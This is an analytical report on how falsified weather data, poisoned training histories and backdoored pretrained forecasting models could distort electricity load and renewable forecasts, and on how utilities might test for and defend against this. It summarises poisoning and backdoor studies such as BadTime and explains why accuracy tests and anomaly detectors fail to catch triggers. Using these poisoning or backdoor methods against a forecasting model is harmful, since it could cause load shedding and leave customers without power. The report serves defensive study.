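An archive of forecasts as issued keeps a forecast corrupted by false observations, even if the weather centre's next run is good. Bad forecasts are kept deliberately, because a load model needs to learn how accurate real forecasts are. If the utility deleted every forecast that missed badly, it would remove ordinary errors along with those caused by false observations, and the model would learn to give forecasts too much weight.

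A utility can more safely judge a suspicious run by comparing it with the runs just before and after it, and with another centre's forecast for the same hour. When the weather is hard to predict, several forecasts often miss in similar ways. If one run is wrong by 15 °C and the others are close, the utility can leave that run out of training until someone finds the cause.

An error of 1 or 2 °C caused by false observations would pass that comparison, but it would have to recur on many days to change a fitted model much. Averaging over many days, as with the utility's own thermometers, would then reveal it. If the daily difference between two centres' forecasts has a standard deviation of 2 °C and the days are independent, the standard deviation of the 90-day average is about 0.2 °C, so a steady shift of 1 °C would stand out. A model upgrade could cause the same shift, so the utility should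 check the centres' change notices before it suspects tampering.

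## Estimating what false weather data does to a load forecast

Weather forecasts are often wrong even when nobody has tampered with them, so a utility first needs to know how much ordinary weather errors affect its load forecasts. It can then estimate how much a falsified temperature would add to the load forecast error, whether the false value is in tomorrow's weather forecast or in the historical data used to fit its model.

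### Ordinary error in a heatwave

On 14 and 15 August 2020, California's grid operator ordered rotating outages that affected more than a million people. The companies that schedule power for Californian customers had planned for about 4.5% too little peak demand each day, a shortfall of more than 2,000 MW. The official analysis listed this as one of three root causes.

One supplier, East Bay Community Energy, later ran a back-cast, rerunning its load model for those days with the weather that actually occurred. Perfect weather data would have cut its day-ahead error on 15 August by nearly 70%, according to *Load forecasting, weather anomalies, data access are key to managing the grid* (Ait-Laoussine and Palazzi, 2021). The original forecast missed by about 5% at peak hours, so an error of about 1.5% would have remained. The supplier's error on a typical day was under 3%.

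Ait-Laoussine worked for the supplier and Palazzi co-founded Myst AI, the company that made the forecasts, so neither was neutral about whether the weather data or the model was at fault. Their explanation is still believable because the model did well once it had the right weather data, even though it lacked the last five days of meter readings. But the grid operator called the heat a 1-in-30-year event, and weather errors probably explain less of the forecast error on an average day.

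Heat alone doesn't make load forecasts much worse. *Reliable Grid Forecasting* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.16 between temperature and the size of the error in 113,376 hourly forecasts of Californian load. Above 30 °C, the average error was 3.4% larger than usual. These figures relate load forecast errors to the temperature itself, not to errors in the temperature forecast, so they are compatible with the back-cast. They suggest that load forecasts don't usually fail on hot days as they did in August 2020.

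*Prediction Markets Beat the Weather Forecast on Tomorrow's High Temperature* (Crosier, 2026) measured the National Blend's errors in seven American cities. Forecasts from the morning before typically missed the day's high by 2.7 °F, or by about 2 °F between July and October. The paper also found that each degree Fahrenheit above 75 °F adds 340 to 480 MW to the evening peak in the utility zone around Chicago. At that rate, an ordinary summer miss of 2 °F makes the load forecast wrong by roughly 700 to 1,000 MW. On any single day, a false temperature that caused a smaller error would be hard to distinguish from ordinary forecast error.

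### Changes of up to 4 °F

Much of the research on false temperatures follows *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Tan and Zhang, 2019), which tested input manipulation on three neural networks trained to forecast Swiss load using temperatures from a commercial web service. The hypothetical attacker could alter the temperatures on the way to the model but did not know the model's parameters. *Data Poisoning* (Agah, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2024), a review of the field, explains that such an attacker can learn how the model behaves either by imitating it with past load and weather data or by sending it trial inputs.

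With unaltered temperatures, the networks' forecasts had a mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) of 1.5% to 1.7%. Changing the temperatures by at most 4 °F raised the error to between 9% and 13%. A simulated grid run on the resulting forecasts had to shed load (cut off customers to keep supply and demand in balance) on 27% to 31% of days.

A change of 4 °F is only about one and a half times the National Blend's typical day-ahead error, so the damage seems disproportionately large. This is partly because the attacker chooses the direction of every change, whereas ordinary errors in different hours partly cancel. But the networks also seem to have been too sensitive to temperature, since their forecasts moved by 2% to 3% of load per degree Fahrenheit. At the 2,600 MW per degree mentioned earlier, PJM's load moves by less than 2% per degree on its hottest weekdays, and Swiss load is probably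 less sensitive to heat because few Swiss homes have air conditioning. The false temperatures probably formed patterns unlike any in the training data, causing the forecasts to change in ways that real demand would not.

The load-shedding result depends heavily on how Chen, Tan and Zhang simplified the grid. It had seven generators, no transmission network and a reserve of 3%, and no operator reviewed the forecasts. If the load forecast is 10% too low, the simulated grid prepares 90% of the power needed plus a 3% reserve, or 0.90 × 1.03 = 92.7% of the load, and must cut off the other 7.3%. A real operator could start fast gas turbines, import power or notice in the morning that demand was running ahead of the forecast. There would also be plenty of idle power stations on a mild day, but there might not be on a very hot one. California ran short in 2020 after planning for only 4.5% too little.

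Another weak point is the assumption that the attacker can send trial inputs to the load model, since few utilities would let a stranger do so. Such access is more plausible where a company sells forecasts as an online service, the example the same group gives in a follow-up paper.

### Work since 2019

That follow-up, *Vulnerabilities of Power System Operations to Load Forecasting Data Injection Attacks* (Chen, Tan and colleagues, 2019), added the missing transmission network. It used two standard test grids with 14 and 118 buses, the points where lines, generators and customers connect. Altering temperatures by a few degrees was highly likely to cause load shedding in the smaller grid, and altering only some local forecasts caused problems across the larger one. The original result therefore does not seem to be due to leaving out the network. However, this was still a simulation by the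 same group, with no operator to question the forecast, and the more targeted attacks require knowledge of the grid's layout.

Chao, Ma and Zhang (2025), in *Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration*, studied the hours after a blackout, when a utility reconnects customers in stages and has little spare power. They simulated a local network split into four microgrids, small areas that can run on their own generators. The forecasting models used 72 hours of past weather and load. Altering four to eight weather values was enough to make the restoration plan fail in three of the microgrids, while the fourth recovered normally. In the worst case, 81% of the demand went unserved.

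The worst failure came from an error of only 22 kW, or 0.8%. The plan expected 2,822 kW of load, and the actual load was 2,844 kW. The Swiss networks had a larger error than this even before they were attacked. Chao and colleagues assume that the forecast would be accurate without an attack, but a plan with so little spare capacity would presumably fail often even then. They recommend keeping more generating capacity in reserve during restoration, which would help with or without an attack.

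*Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?* (2026) altered the wind, solar and load forecasts used by a model that predicts electricity prices. A factory then uses the predicted prices to decide when to consume power. The price forecasts changed significantly, but the most extreme examples involved large changes to the inputs, of about one standard deviation.

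Researchers have also proposed defences. Tang, Jiao and colleagues, in *Enabling Cyberattack-Resilient Load Forecasting through Adversarial Machine Learning*, trained neural networks on deliberately altered inputs so that the networks would learn to cope with them. This works best against changes similar to those in the training examples. Dezvarei, Tomsovic and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Physical-Based Constraints in Short-Term Load Forecasting*, compared the load forecasts for two neighbouring Texas zones, on the theory that a false temperature in one would disturb their usual relationship. They added random noise to one zone's temperatures and recalculated several measures of similarity between the forecasts. The simplest measure changed by less than 0.1%. The most sensitive one rose by 41% with one load model and fell by 29% with another, so it is unclear what threshold a utility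 would use for an alarm. Dezvarei and colleagues acknowledge that the measures aren't reliable across scenarios.

### How false history flattens the slope

Poisoning has received less attention than input manipulation, which Agah and colleagues attribute to an assumption that model training is secure. That assumption is doubtful for weather data. In *Temperature anomaly detection for electric load forecasting*, Sobhani, Hong and Martin (2020) observe that many load forecasters use vendors' temperature histories "in full faith" although defects remain. In *Poisoning Attack on Load Forecasting*, Liang, He and Chen (2019) showed that altered training data could corrupt both regression and neural-network models even when the defender screened the data for outliers. Agah and colleagues report that Liang, He and Chen altered the load history, the temperature history, and both together.

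To see how poisoning works, suppose a region uses 11,200 MW on mild days of 24 °C and 14,200 MW on hot days of 34 °C. Load therefore rises by 300 MW per degree, and the region should need 14,800 MW on a 36 °C day.

Suppose the training history records every hot day as 36 °C instead of 34 °C, while the load figures are correct. The same 3,000 MW rise now appears to take 12 degrees, so the fitted slope falls to 250 MW per degree. On a day that really reaches 36 °C, with an accurate temperature forecast, the model predicts 14,200 MW, which is 600 MW too low. It is also 500 MW too low on an ordinary hot day of 34 °C, but still correct on mild days.

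Falsifying only some of the hot days makes the calculation slightly longer. The fitted slope is

slope = Cov(T, L) / Var(T)

where T is the recorded temperature and L the load. Let hot and mild days be equally common, with one hot day in ten recorded as 36 °C. The average recorded temperature is then 29.1 °C, the covariance is 7,650 and the variance is 26.19, which gives a slope of about 292 MW per degree. The line passes through the average load of 12,700 MW at 29.1 °C, so the forecast for 36 °C is 12,700 + 292.1 × 6.9, or about 14,715 MW. The shortfall is about 85 MW.

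| Share of hot days falsified | Fitted slope (MW per °C) | Forecast for a real 36 °C day (MW) | Shortfall (MW) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 300 | 14,800 | 0 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 14,791 | 9 |
| 1 in 10 | 292 | 14,715 | 85 |
| 1 in 2 | 268 | 14,444 | 356 |
| All | 250 | 14,200 | 600 |

Poisoning therefore causes only a small error, and does so slowly, unless an attacker can alter a large part of the training history. Adding 2 °C to a single live weather forecast would immediately change that day's load forecast by 600 MW. Causing the same error through the training history would require falsifying every hot day on record. However, the damage from poisoning lasts until somebody cleans the history and refits the model.

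The direction of the error also matters. If the historical data listed every hot day as 32 °C, the slope would rise to 375 MW per degree and the model would forecast 900 MW too much for a 36 °C day. This error is larger, but it mostly wastes money on unneeded power stations, while a forecast that is too low can leave customers without power.

The "one hot day in ten" scenario is more plausible than it sounds, because many load models learn a separate temperature response for each part of the year. *A robust support vector regression model for electric load forecasting* (Luo, Hong and colleagues, 2022) describes a common benchmark in which the effect of temperature can vary with both the hour and the month. July forecasts then depend mainly on past Julys, so one bad July in a ten-year history is a tenth of the data that matters for those forecasts.

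### When robust fitting helps

Ordinary regression squares each error, so a few badly wrong records can shift the fitted line a long way. Robust regression gives such records less influence. Jiao, Tang and colleagues apply it to load forecasting in *Ensuring Cyberattack-Resilient Load Forecasting with A Robust Statistical Method*. The 2022 model by Luo and colleagues gives each record a weight that shrinks towards zero when the record lies unusually far from a preliminary fit.

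Most tests of these methods falsify the load history and leave the weather data unchanged. Luo, Hong and Fang (2018), in *Benchmarking robustness of load forecasting models under data integrity attacks*, multiplied randomly chosen loads by false factors and compared four kinds of model. Support vector regression, which ignores small errors and doesn't square large ones, was the most robust, and ordinary multiple regression was nearly as good. All four failed when the corruption was large. The 2022 paper reports that earlier robust models could not forecast accurately once an attack affected more than 40% of the data. *A Self-scaled Approximate ℓ₀ Regularization Robust Model for Outlier Detection* (2025) tested another outlier-resistant regression by raising a share of past loads in the same benchmark.

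The results carry over to false temperatures to some extent, because a record that pairs 36 °C with 14,200 MW looks the same as a 36 °C day on which somebody lowered the load by 600 MW. With one hot day in ten falsified, a line that minimises the sum of absolute errors recovers the true slope of 300 exactly, because the other nine hot days still fit it.

But when all the hot days are false, every record lies exactly on the wrong line, so none is an outlier. Robust regression then gives the same slope of 250 as ordinary regression. To find the error, the utility needs outside evidence, such as readings from a second station or an older copy of the data.

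A real case of faulty historical weather data turned up in November 2026, with no sign of an attack. Neupane (2026), in *Forecasting Daily Household Electricity Demand in a Hot-Arid City*, examined a public dataset covering five years of electricity use in 38 homes in Erbil, Iraq. On 68% of dates, at least one temperature value recurred exactly on two or more other dates. The daily averages have eight or more decimal places, so these repeats are very unlikely to be chance. The suspect dates form three blocks of about a year each, which suggests somebody filled gaps by copying the same annual sequence three times.

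The copied weather still had warm summers and cold winters, and its correlation with electricity use was −0.53, so a quick look at a chart of load against temperature might have raised no concern. Adding this weather data improved none of the models that Neupane tested both with and without it. The models could forecast from recent consumption and the calendar instead. Neupane regards the value of weather for these homes as unresolved, since the copied data can't show whether accurate weather data would help.

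False temperatures will hardly affect a load model that hardly reacts to temperature. This low sensitivity may mean the model is safe, or that its training history was so poor that it learned nothing from the weather.

### A steady error that does no harm until someone fixes it

Some false data causes no forecasting error. Suppose a thermometer reads 2 °C too high in both the training history and live use. The model learns that a reading of 26 °C means 11,200 MW and a reading of 36 °C means 14,200 MW, so its slope is still 300 MW per degree. When the real temperature is 36 °C, the live feed gives 38 °C, and the model correctly forecasts 14,800 MW.

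Then a technician replaces the thermometer. The live feed now gives the true 36 °C, but the model still treats that reading as 34 °C, so the forecast is 600 MW too low. Here are the four possible combinations for a day when the true temperature is 36 °C.

| Training history | Live feed | Load forecast (MW) | Error (MW) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | Correct | 14,800 | 0 |
| Correct | 2 °C too high | 15,400 | +600 |
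| 2 °C too high | Correct | 14,200 | −600 |
| 2 °C too high | 2 °C too high | 14,800 | 0 |

The error after the repair is 600 MW at every temperature. On a mild day that is more than 5% of the load, so the control room should notice within a day or two. The poisoned model in the earlier example is more dangerous in this respect because it is accurate on mild days and fails only in the heat.

The result is exact for a straight line, and it also holds for a curve if the model can learn where the curve bends. It is slightly inaccurate if the model uses a threshold fixed in advance, for example by counting only degrees above 18 °C, because the bias pushes some cool days over the threshold.

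Switching vendors can have the same effect as replacing the thermometer. If the old vendor's temperatures ran 2 °C warm and the new vendor's are accurate, the load forecast will get worse when the utility switches. The utility should correct the history and refit the model before it switches the live feed, or temporarily add the old bias to the new feed. Correcting the history but not the live feed is no better, since it produces the case in the second row of the table.

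The example also shows that an accuracy test on past data cannot detect a bias present in both the model's history and its live feed, because the test data contains the same bias.

### Testing a utility's own model

A real load model has too many inputs for hand calculation, but a utility can get the same kind of answer by altering a copy of its data and refitting the model. The utility needs the data, code and settings that reproduce the current model, and a test period that includes very hot and very cold days.

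The test period should come after the training data. In *An AI-Based Decision-Support Pipeline for Day-Ahead Photovoltaic Forecasting* (2026), a solar model's error was 35% higher when the test moved forward through time than when it held out days at random, with the same type of weather forecast as input.

The utility then alters one source (an origin on the tracing diagram) at a time. It has to apply the change everywhere the source's data is used, at the weight the data actually has there. Several kinds of change are worth trying.

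| Change to the data | What it imitates |
| --- | --- |
| Add 2 °C to every value | A badly placed thermometer, or a change of vendor |
| Add 2 °C on the hottest tenth of days | Heating by the sun, or tampering aimed at the peak |
| Add 2 °C throughout one summer | A fault that somebody later repaired |
| Copy one year's weather over another | Careless gap-filling, as apparently happened in Erbil |
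| Shift every value by one hour | A mistake with time zones or daylight saving |

A utility can measure the effect of input manipulation by feeding altered live data to its existing model. To measure the effect of poisoning, it refits the model on altered history and runs it on unaltered live data. It should also alter both, then restore only the live data, to see how correcting the live data without refitting the model would change the forecast.

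Only the weather data should differ between runs. *Systematic Evaluation of TabPFN-TS and Chronos-2 for Zero-Shot Heat Load Forecasting* (2026) reports a related test on district heating, which supplies buildings with heat through pipes. The test made 208 daily forecasts with measured temperatures and repeated them with forecast temperatures, using the same heat-load histories, starting times and targets. The difference between two such runs is much easier to interpret than a difference between forecasts for different months.

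For each run, the utility should record the signed change in the forecast, in megawatts, at perhaps the 50 hours of highest load, because an annual average can hide errors in those hours. Suppose only 5% of days in the invented region are hot, the rest are mild, and the history records all the hot days as 36 °C. The fitted slope is still 250 MW per °C, and the forecast for every real 34 °C day is 500 MW, or 3.5%, too low. Yet the MAPE for the whole year rises by less than 0.2 percentage points.

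Experimental evidence supports looking beyond average error. In *Mind the Intention*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in models that forecast small generators and other equipment on local networks, and found that the size of a forecast error alone does not determine how much damage it does. Their method cost the simulated network more than an earlier method did because it concentrated on the hours and quantities that mattered most to the network's operation. A utility that can run its scheduling software on the altered forecasts should also record the extra cost and any shortfall in reserves.

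Refitting a neural network on identical data can give slightly different forecasts, because training usually starts from random numbers. The utility should therefore refit the model several times on the unaltered data to measure this variation. If those forecasts differ by 80 MW at the peak, a change of 85 MW in one run on altered data is weak evidence that the false data caused it, and the utility would have to average several runs on each dataset.

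Uniform changes imitate broken instruments well but may understate what a capable attacker could do. In the restoration study by Chao and colleagues, altering ten carefully chosen weather values increased the forecast error by an average of 2.4 to 3.4 times as much as a standard attack. As a rough check, the utility can change each hour's temperature separately and add up the sizes of the resulting changes in the forecast. If the total is far larger than the response to a uniform change, the model relies on temperature differences between hours that real weather may seldom produce, and it would probably benefit from fewer or smoother temperature inputs.

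The utility should compare the results with its ordinary forecast error and its reserve. A region that already copes with misses of 700 MW can probably manage one false forecast that adds 600 MW. A lasting bias of 600 MW is worse, because it adds to any ordinary miss in the same direction and can turn 700 MW into 1,300 MW. The utility should repeat the test after it changes the model or a supplier, since a new model may depend much more on one source than the old one did.

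### Wind, solar and outage models

The same test works for wind power, but the effect of a fixed change in wind speed depends on the starting speed. Take a 1,000 MW wind farm whose turbines reach full output at 12 metres per second, with output rising as the cube of wind speed below that. At 8 metres per second it produces about 296 MW. If the forecast speed is 1 metre per second too high, the predicted output is 422 MW, an error of 126 MW. At 14 metres per second the same error doesn't change the predicted output, because the turbines are already at full output. Near 25 metres per second, where many turbines shut down to prevent damage, it could produce a forecast of no output when the farm is actually at full output. A wind test should therefore cover the whole range of speeds and report the results for each part of the range separately.

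The utility also needs archived forecasts of the right age. *The Hidden Look-Ahead* (2026) found that using a forecast run one day older made wind forecasts 25% to 35% less accurate, compared with about 10% for solar and 1.5% to 3% for demand. Using the wrong run for the baseline could easily cause a larger error than the effect the utility is trying to measure. It should select each run by when its files became available, not by the time printed on them.

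Grid operators sometimes order wind and solar farms to reduce their output, which makes a windy hour with little generation look like a false wind reading. The test data needs either a record of those orders or an estimate of what the farms could have produced.

*Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Wind Power Forecasts* (2023) found that one type of neural network, used to forecast individual wind farms, was fairly robust to every attack it tested. This is a counterexample to the Swiss result, but it isn't evidence that the paper's other model, which forecasts wind power for all of Germany, is robust. As Imgrund and colleagues point out, earlier studies of attacks on renewable forecasts assumed the attacker had direct access to the forecasts or to past generation data, so they don't show what a false weather observation would do.

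For solar power, the utility should alter sunlight only in daylight hours and keep it below what a clear sky would allow, because a simple range check would reject anything else. Even without false data, the error in the solar study mentioned above was 13% higher with day-ahead weather forecasts than with analyses of the actual weather. Where many customers have rooftop panels, the utility should alter the sunlight data in its load model the same way, because overestimating sunlight makes the predicted demand on the grid too low.

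Outage models are the hardest to test because they have so few severe storms to learn from. They also affect different decisions. *A Weather Foundation Model for the Power Grid* (2025), about a weather model adapted for the Canadian utility Hydro-Québec, mentions placing crews and mobile transformers ahead of severe weather. A test should therefore record how many crews the utility would send to each district based on the model's output, because a percentage error across the whole territory would not reveal that crews were sent to the wrong place.

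Once the utility has matched its storm and damage records by time and place, it can alter one storm's record at a time and refit the model. Suppose a storm brought gusts of 35 metres per second but is recorded at 25. The refitted model will predict too much damage from moderate storms, and the utility will pay for standby crews it doesn't need. If the history contains only 12 severe storms, this one record is a twelfth of the evidence about them.

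The test is worth repeating with the same storm left out of the training data. If removing the storm's accurate record changes the crew numbers as much as falsifying it does, the model was trained on too few storms for the test to reveal much about tampering. The utility would then do better to collect data on more storms first, perhaps from neighbouring utilities.

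## Vetting a pretrained forecasting model before use

When a utility fits its own load model, it can alter the training data, refit the model and see what changes. It can't do this with a pretrained forecasting model, because the publisher trained it, often on data that outsiders can't fully examine. The utility receives a file of numbers, called weights, and nobody can tell from reading them how the model will behave.

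### How the models work

Amazon's Chronos-2, Google's TimesFM, Salesforce's Moirai, and TiRex, from the Austrian company NXAI, are all available to download. Nixtla's TimeGPT runs on the company's servers, so customers send in their data and get a forecast back.

During pretraining, developers show a model many time series, from retail sales to road traffic, and adjust its weights until it predicts missing stretches well. To forecast load, a utility gives the model a stretch of recent load history, called the context. The model cuts the context into short pieces, converts each piece into a list of numbers, and calculates how the series is likely to continue. Using a model this way, without changing its weights, is called zero-shot forecasting.

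Chronos-2 also accepts covariates, so a utility can supply past temperatures alongside past loads, plus the temperature forecast for the hours it wants to predict. Its training data did not include this region, so the model has to infer from these inputs how many megawatts each degree adds.

*FETS Benchmark* (Obermeier, Pruckner and colleagues, 2026) found that accuracy stopped improving once the context reached about 2,000 time steps, or three weeks of 15-minute data. One week of false temperatures would make up a third of that context, compared with about 0.2% of a ten-year training history. It could therefore distort forecasts much more in the context than in the training history, and do so immediately. But the false week would drop out of the context within three weeks, without anyone refitting the model. The benchmark didn't test falsified contexts, so the size of the effect is unknown.

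The newest versions in the 2026 benchmarks are Chronos-2, TimesFM 2.5, TiRex-2 and Moirai 2.0. The version matters because capabilities can change between releases; TiRex-2 can use covariates, for instance, but the original TiRex can't. Researchers also disagree about what some versions can do. *Benchmarking Time Series Foundation Models for Load Forecasting Under Covariate Uncertainty* (Kaljevic, Arzola and Zhang, 2026) lists TimesFM 2.5 and Moirai 2.0 as unable to use covariates, but Obermeier and colleagues say both can. They probably disagree about TimesFM because it handles covariates with a separate regression outside the main network. In the FETS benchmark, adding covariates this way raised its median error on load from 0.037 to 0.106, on a scale where 0.04 is roughly 4% of average load.

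Publishers disclose different amounts about their training data. Amazon has released the data used to train the first Chronos model, while Datadog trained Toto 2.0 without any public time series, so outsiders have little to check. According to Obermeier and colleagues, Chronos-2 learned to use covariates entirely from synthetic data. It therefore had little opportunity to learn a wrong response to temperature from false records in a public weather archive. Even a full list of datasets doesn't prove that the developer's copies were clean.

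There is little documented use of pretrained forecasting models by utilities. Bayernwerk Netz, a German distribution company, co-funded the project behind the FETS benchmark, and researchers have tested the models on data from several grid operators. None of the 2026 benchmarks describes a control room that relies on such a model.

### How well they forecast load

The FETS benchmark covers 54 series from nine kinds of energy data. Each model forecast up to 288 time steps ahead (three days for most series) from 35 starting points and with three lengths of context. The baselines were XGBoost and random forest, two common methods based on decision trees, both trained separately on each series. The error measure was the root mean squared error divided by the average size of the actual values.

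Across all the data, Chronos-2 with covariates had a median error of 0.472 and TiRex-2 had 0.474, compared with 0.611 for XGBoost and 0.696 for random forest. Errors for load alone were much smaller. Chronos-2 scored 0.038 and the better of two XGBoost versions scored 0.052. Toto 2.0, which takes no weather data, had the lowest error, 0.036.

These results probably make the pretrained models look slightly better than they are. The researchers chose the tree models' settings using at most the last 5,000 time steps of training data (about 52 days at 15-minute resolution), although they trained the final models on the full history. The test period was also short, about 47 days for most series, so it may have contained few holidays.

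Holidays mattered in a longer test. Hertel, Pütz and colleagues (2026), in *A Benchmark for Electrical Load Forecasting Across Grid Levels*, made a new four-day forecast every hour for TransnetBW's control area throughout 2024 and 2025. They also tested forecasts for 200 local feeders (the lines that supply neighbourhoods) and 287 individual customers in Portugal. The table gives the average error as a percentage of average load.

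| Model | Control area | Feeders | Customers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transformer network, trained locally | 2.22 | 19.2 | 7.99 |
| Chronos-2, zero-shot | 2.88 | 19.4 | 7.92 |
| LightGBM (decision trees), trained locally | 2.87 | 21.1 | 8.86 |
| Load from the last similar day | 5.49 | 33.5 | 10.35 |

In the control area, Chronos-2 did no better than LightGBM and clearly worse than the locally trained Transformer, a type of neural network that Chronos-2 also uses. Its largest errors came around public holidays. For example, it predicted too much load in the week before Christmas and did not account for a long weekend after Ascension Day. Giving it data on school holidays and long weekends reduced its average error only from 186.5 MW to 180 MW, compared with 143.6 MW for the Transformer. However, Chronos-2 was the most accurate model for forecasts two to six hours ahead.

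Chronos-2's narrow win on the Portuguese customers deserves less weight because its pretraining data included the earlier part of those same series, so the test does not show how it performs on unfamiliar data. The control-area errors are also somewhat understated because the test again treated ERA5 data as a perfect weather forecast.

Kaljevic and colleagues tested day-ahead forecasts over a full year. With perfect knowledge of the next day's covariates, Chronos-2 had a MAPE of 2.47% for California, compared with 2.40% for TimesNet, a locally trained network. Fine-tuning Chronos-2 on Californian data reduced its MAPE to 2.13%.

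A pretrained model therefore looks most useful to a utility with a short history or hundreds of small series to forecast. A grid operator with ten years of data has less reason to take on the extra risk. Hertel and colleagues' Transformer took less than 12 minutes to train for the control area once they had chosen its settings.

### Changing the weather source is a weak test of false data

Obermeier and colleagues also ran Chronos-2 with four combinations of weather data, drawn from archived forecasts, ERA5 and the forecast available at the time. Its error for German load was 0.025 with three of the combinations and 0.023 with the fourth. The results for French load were almost the same. These small differences don't rule out greater harm from false weather data.

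But all four combinations used genuine weather data, and genuine sources mostly agree about whether an afternoon was hot. Three of the four also used the same forecast for the hours being predicted and differed only in the past weather they supplied. The test shows that a utility can probably switch between reasonable weather sources when forecasting national load without losing much accuracy, but it didn't measure the effect of altered data, such as adding 5 °C to tomorrow's forecast.

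The result also doesn't apply to other models or uses. TiRex-2's error for German load ranged from 0.038 to 0.049 depending on the source. Chronos-2's error for German solar power ranged from 0.195 to 0.264.

The benchmark by Kaljevic and colleagues comes closer to a test of false data, because they added random noise to the covariates for the day ahead. They set the size of the noise by how badly a simple statistical model predicted each covariate, then multiplied it by 0.5, 1 or 5. One of their datasets, from an unnamed North American utility, has temperature as its only weather input. These are the MAPE figures for it:

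| Temperature forecast for the next day | Chronos-2, zero-shot | Chronos-2, fine-tuned | TimesNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 2.86% | 2.69% | 3.14% |
| Perfect | 2.31% | 1.99% | 2.24% |
| Noise × 1 | 2.62% | 2.58% | 2.47% |
| Noise × 5 | 5.47% | 5.62% | 5.33% |

The temperature forecast still helped Chronos-2 when the noise was moderate, but with the largest noise, the model's error was nearly double its error without a temperature forecast. The model therefore could not effectively ignore bad weather data. Fine-tuning increased the harm from noise, presumably because it taught the model to rely more on temperature.

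The noise was independent from hour to hour and averaged zero, but an attacker or a faulty feed might shift a whole afternoon's values in one direction. The data also dates from 1987 to 1991. A utility can easily run a more relevant test by applying the changes from the previous section to its own weather data, once in the context and once in the forecast.

### What can be wrong with a downloaded model

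The most immediate danger is that loading a model file can run a malicious program on the utility's computer. Many model files use Python's pickle format, which can contain instructions as well as numbers. The safetensors format avoids this because it holds only numbers and a short description of how they are arranged. Using models from some repositories also involves running the publisher's custom code, which carries the same danger even if the weights are in a safe format.

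A file can also come from the wrong source. Anyone can open an account with a name close to Amazon's or Google's and upload an altered copy of a model. If a publisher deletes or renames its account, someone else may be able to register the old name, and a script that still points there could download the new owner's files. An intruder who takes over the real account can replace the weights without changing the address.

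A model may have been trained on bad data even if its file is genuine and its publisher is honest. Developers collect training series from many public archives, and someone could have poisoned one of them before the developers copied it.

A more ordinary problem is overlap between training and test data, which makes a model look more accurate than it is. Obermeier and colleagues checked their datasets against the published training sources and found none of them there. They also repeated the comparison on the series least likely to have leaked, including private heating and industrial data. The pretrained models still had lower median errors, at 0.36 to 0.39 compared with 0.46 for XGBoost. Undisclosed sources could still overlap, but this is fairly good evidence that memorised data doesn't explain the overall result.

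A backdoor is the hardest problem to find. A backdoored model forecasts normally until a particular pattern, the trigger, appears in its input, and then produces a forecast that the attacker chose in advance. The attacker has to plant the backdoor first and later get the trigger into the live data, possibly through a weather feed.

### Backdoor experiments on forecasting models

*Beyond Immediate Activation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) credits a 2024 method, BackTime, with introducing backdoors to the forecasting of several related series. A BackTime attacker can alter the training data but doesn't know which model the victim will train on it. The false forecast begins immediately after the trigger. Liu and colleagues developed a version in which it can begin later, and at different times for different series.

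The researchers poisoned 3% of the time points in each dataset and made forecasts 12 steps ahead. They measured how far the triggered forecasts were from the attacker's chosen pattern, so a lower number means a stronger attack. On weather data, the average distance was about 3.5 for the delayed method and 23.2 for BackTime. The gap was much smaller on data from Chinese power transformers, the dataset closest to a utility's own. The two versions of the delayed method scored 2.2 and 2.9 on that data, BackTime scored 2.7, and a fixed random pattern scored 3.7. The comparison also puts BackTime at a disadvantage, because the researchers tested it with delays it wasn't built for.

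*BadTime* (Xiang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker with more control. The victim sends its data to a dishonest outside company for training. The company can change the data and the training procedure, but not the model's architecture, which the victim can inspect. It poisons 10% of the training samples by default, though the attack still worked with 1%.

The researchers tested the BadTime backdoor on six kinds of model and seven datasets, including power transformers, electricity customers and weather. For forecasts 96 steps long, the average distance from the attacker's pattern was 0.29, compared with about 0.72 for models without a backdoor. With BackTime, another backdoor attack, the distance was 0.67, so it had almost no effect. The BadTime backdoor raised the error on normal data by an average of only 0.7%. It also worked on forecasts of 720 steps, or 30 days of hourly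 data, although less precisely.

Two anomaly detectors, set to flag 5% of normal inputs, flagged an average of no more than 8% of inputs containing the BadTime trigger on any dataset. Liu and colleagues also found that a detector did little better than guessing at finding their poisoned training data. A utility shouldn't expect general-purpose screening to catch a trigger designed to look like ordinary data.

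The BadTime and delayed-activation experiments, like the local-network study by Chen, Xie and colleagues, used models trained for one task. They didn't attack Chronos-2 or any other large pretrained model, and it isn't clear how far their results apply to such models. If somebody poisoned 3% of an archive that made up a thousandth of a model's training data, the poisoned share would be 0.003%, far below the 1% in the BadTime test. A dishonest publisher, or an intruder who retrains the weights and uploads them again, would not be limited by the archive's small share. For a utility, the BadTime scenario therefore seems closest to the risk of downloading an altered copy.

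### Why a good test score can't rule out a backdoor

An accuracy test measures a model's errors on the test inputs. If none of those inputs contains a backdoor's trigger, a model with that backdoor can score as well as a clean one.

A longer test hardly helps to detect the backdoor. If genuine data matches the trigger by chance once in a million forecasts, a full year of hourly tests (8,760 forecasts) has less than a 1% chance of activating the backdoor even once. A single activation that made the forecast wrong by 30% would add only about 0.003 percentage points to the year's MAPE.

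Trying random inputs is unlikely to reveal a backdoor, because a trigger may involve particular values in several series at particular times, and there are far too many combinations to try. Inspecting the model's architecture doesn't help either, since BadTime leaves it unchanged.

### What fine-tuning removes

Further training on clean data can overwrite a backdoor. Xiang and colleagues tested this and pruning, which removes the parts of the network least active on normal data. They scored each defence from 0% (the backdoor was intact) to 100% (the triggered forecasts were as far from the attacker's pattern as a clean model's). The columns show how much of the original training data the defender had in clean form.

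| Dataset | Fine-tuning, 10% of data | Fine-tuning, 50% of data | Pruning and fine-tuning, 10% | Pruning and fine-tuning, 50% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Power transformers, hourly | 65.4% | 88.8% | 75.4% | 96.3% |
| Power transformers, every 15 minutes | 28.9% | 85.7% | 69.4% | 98.2% |
| Weather | 34.2% | 94.5% | 30.0% | 62.0% |

Pruning alone removed between 12% and about 34%, even though it cut 90% of the channels in the last block of the network. Combining pruning with fine-tuning helped on the power data but did worse than fine-tuning alone on the weather data. All three defences left accuracy on normal data close to that of a clean model, so the victim couldn't use accuracy to tell whether the backdoor was gone.

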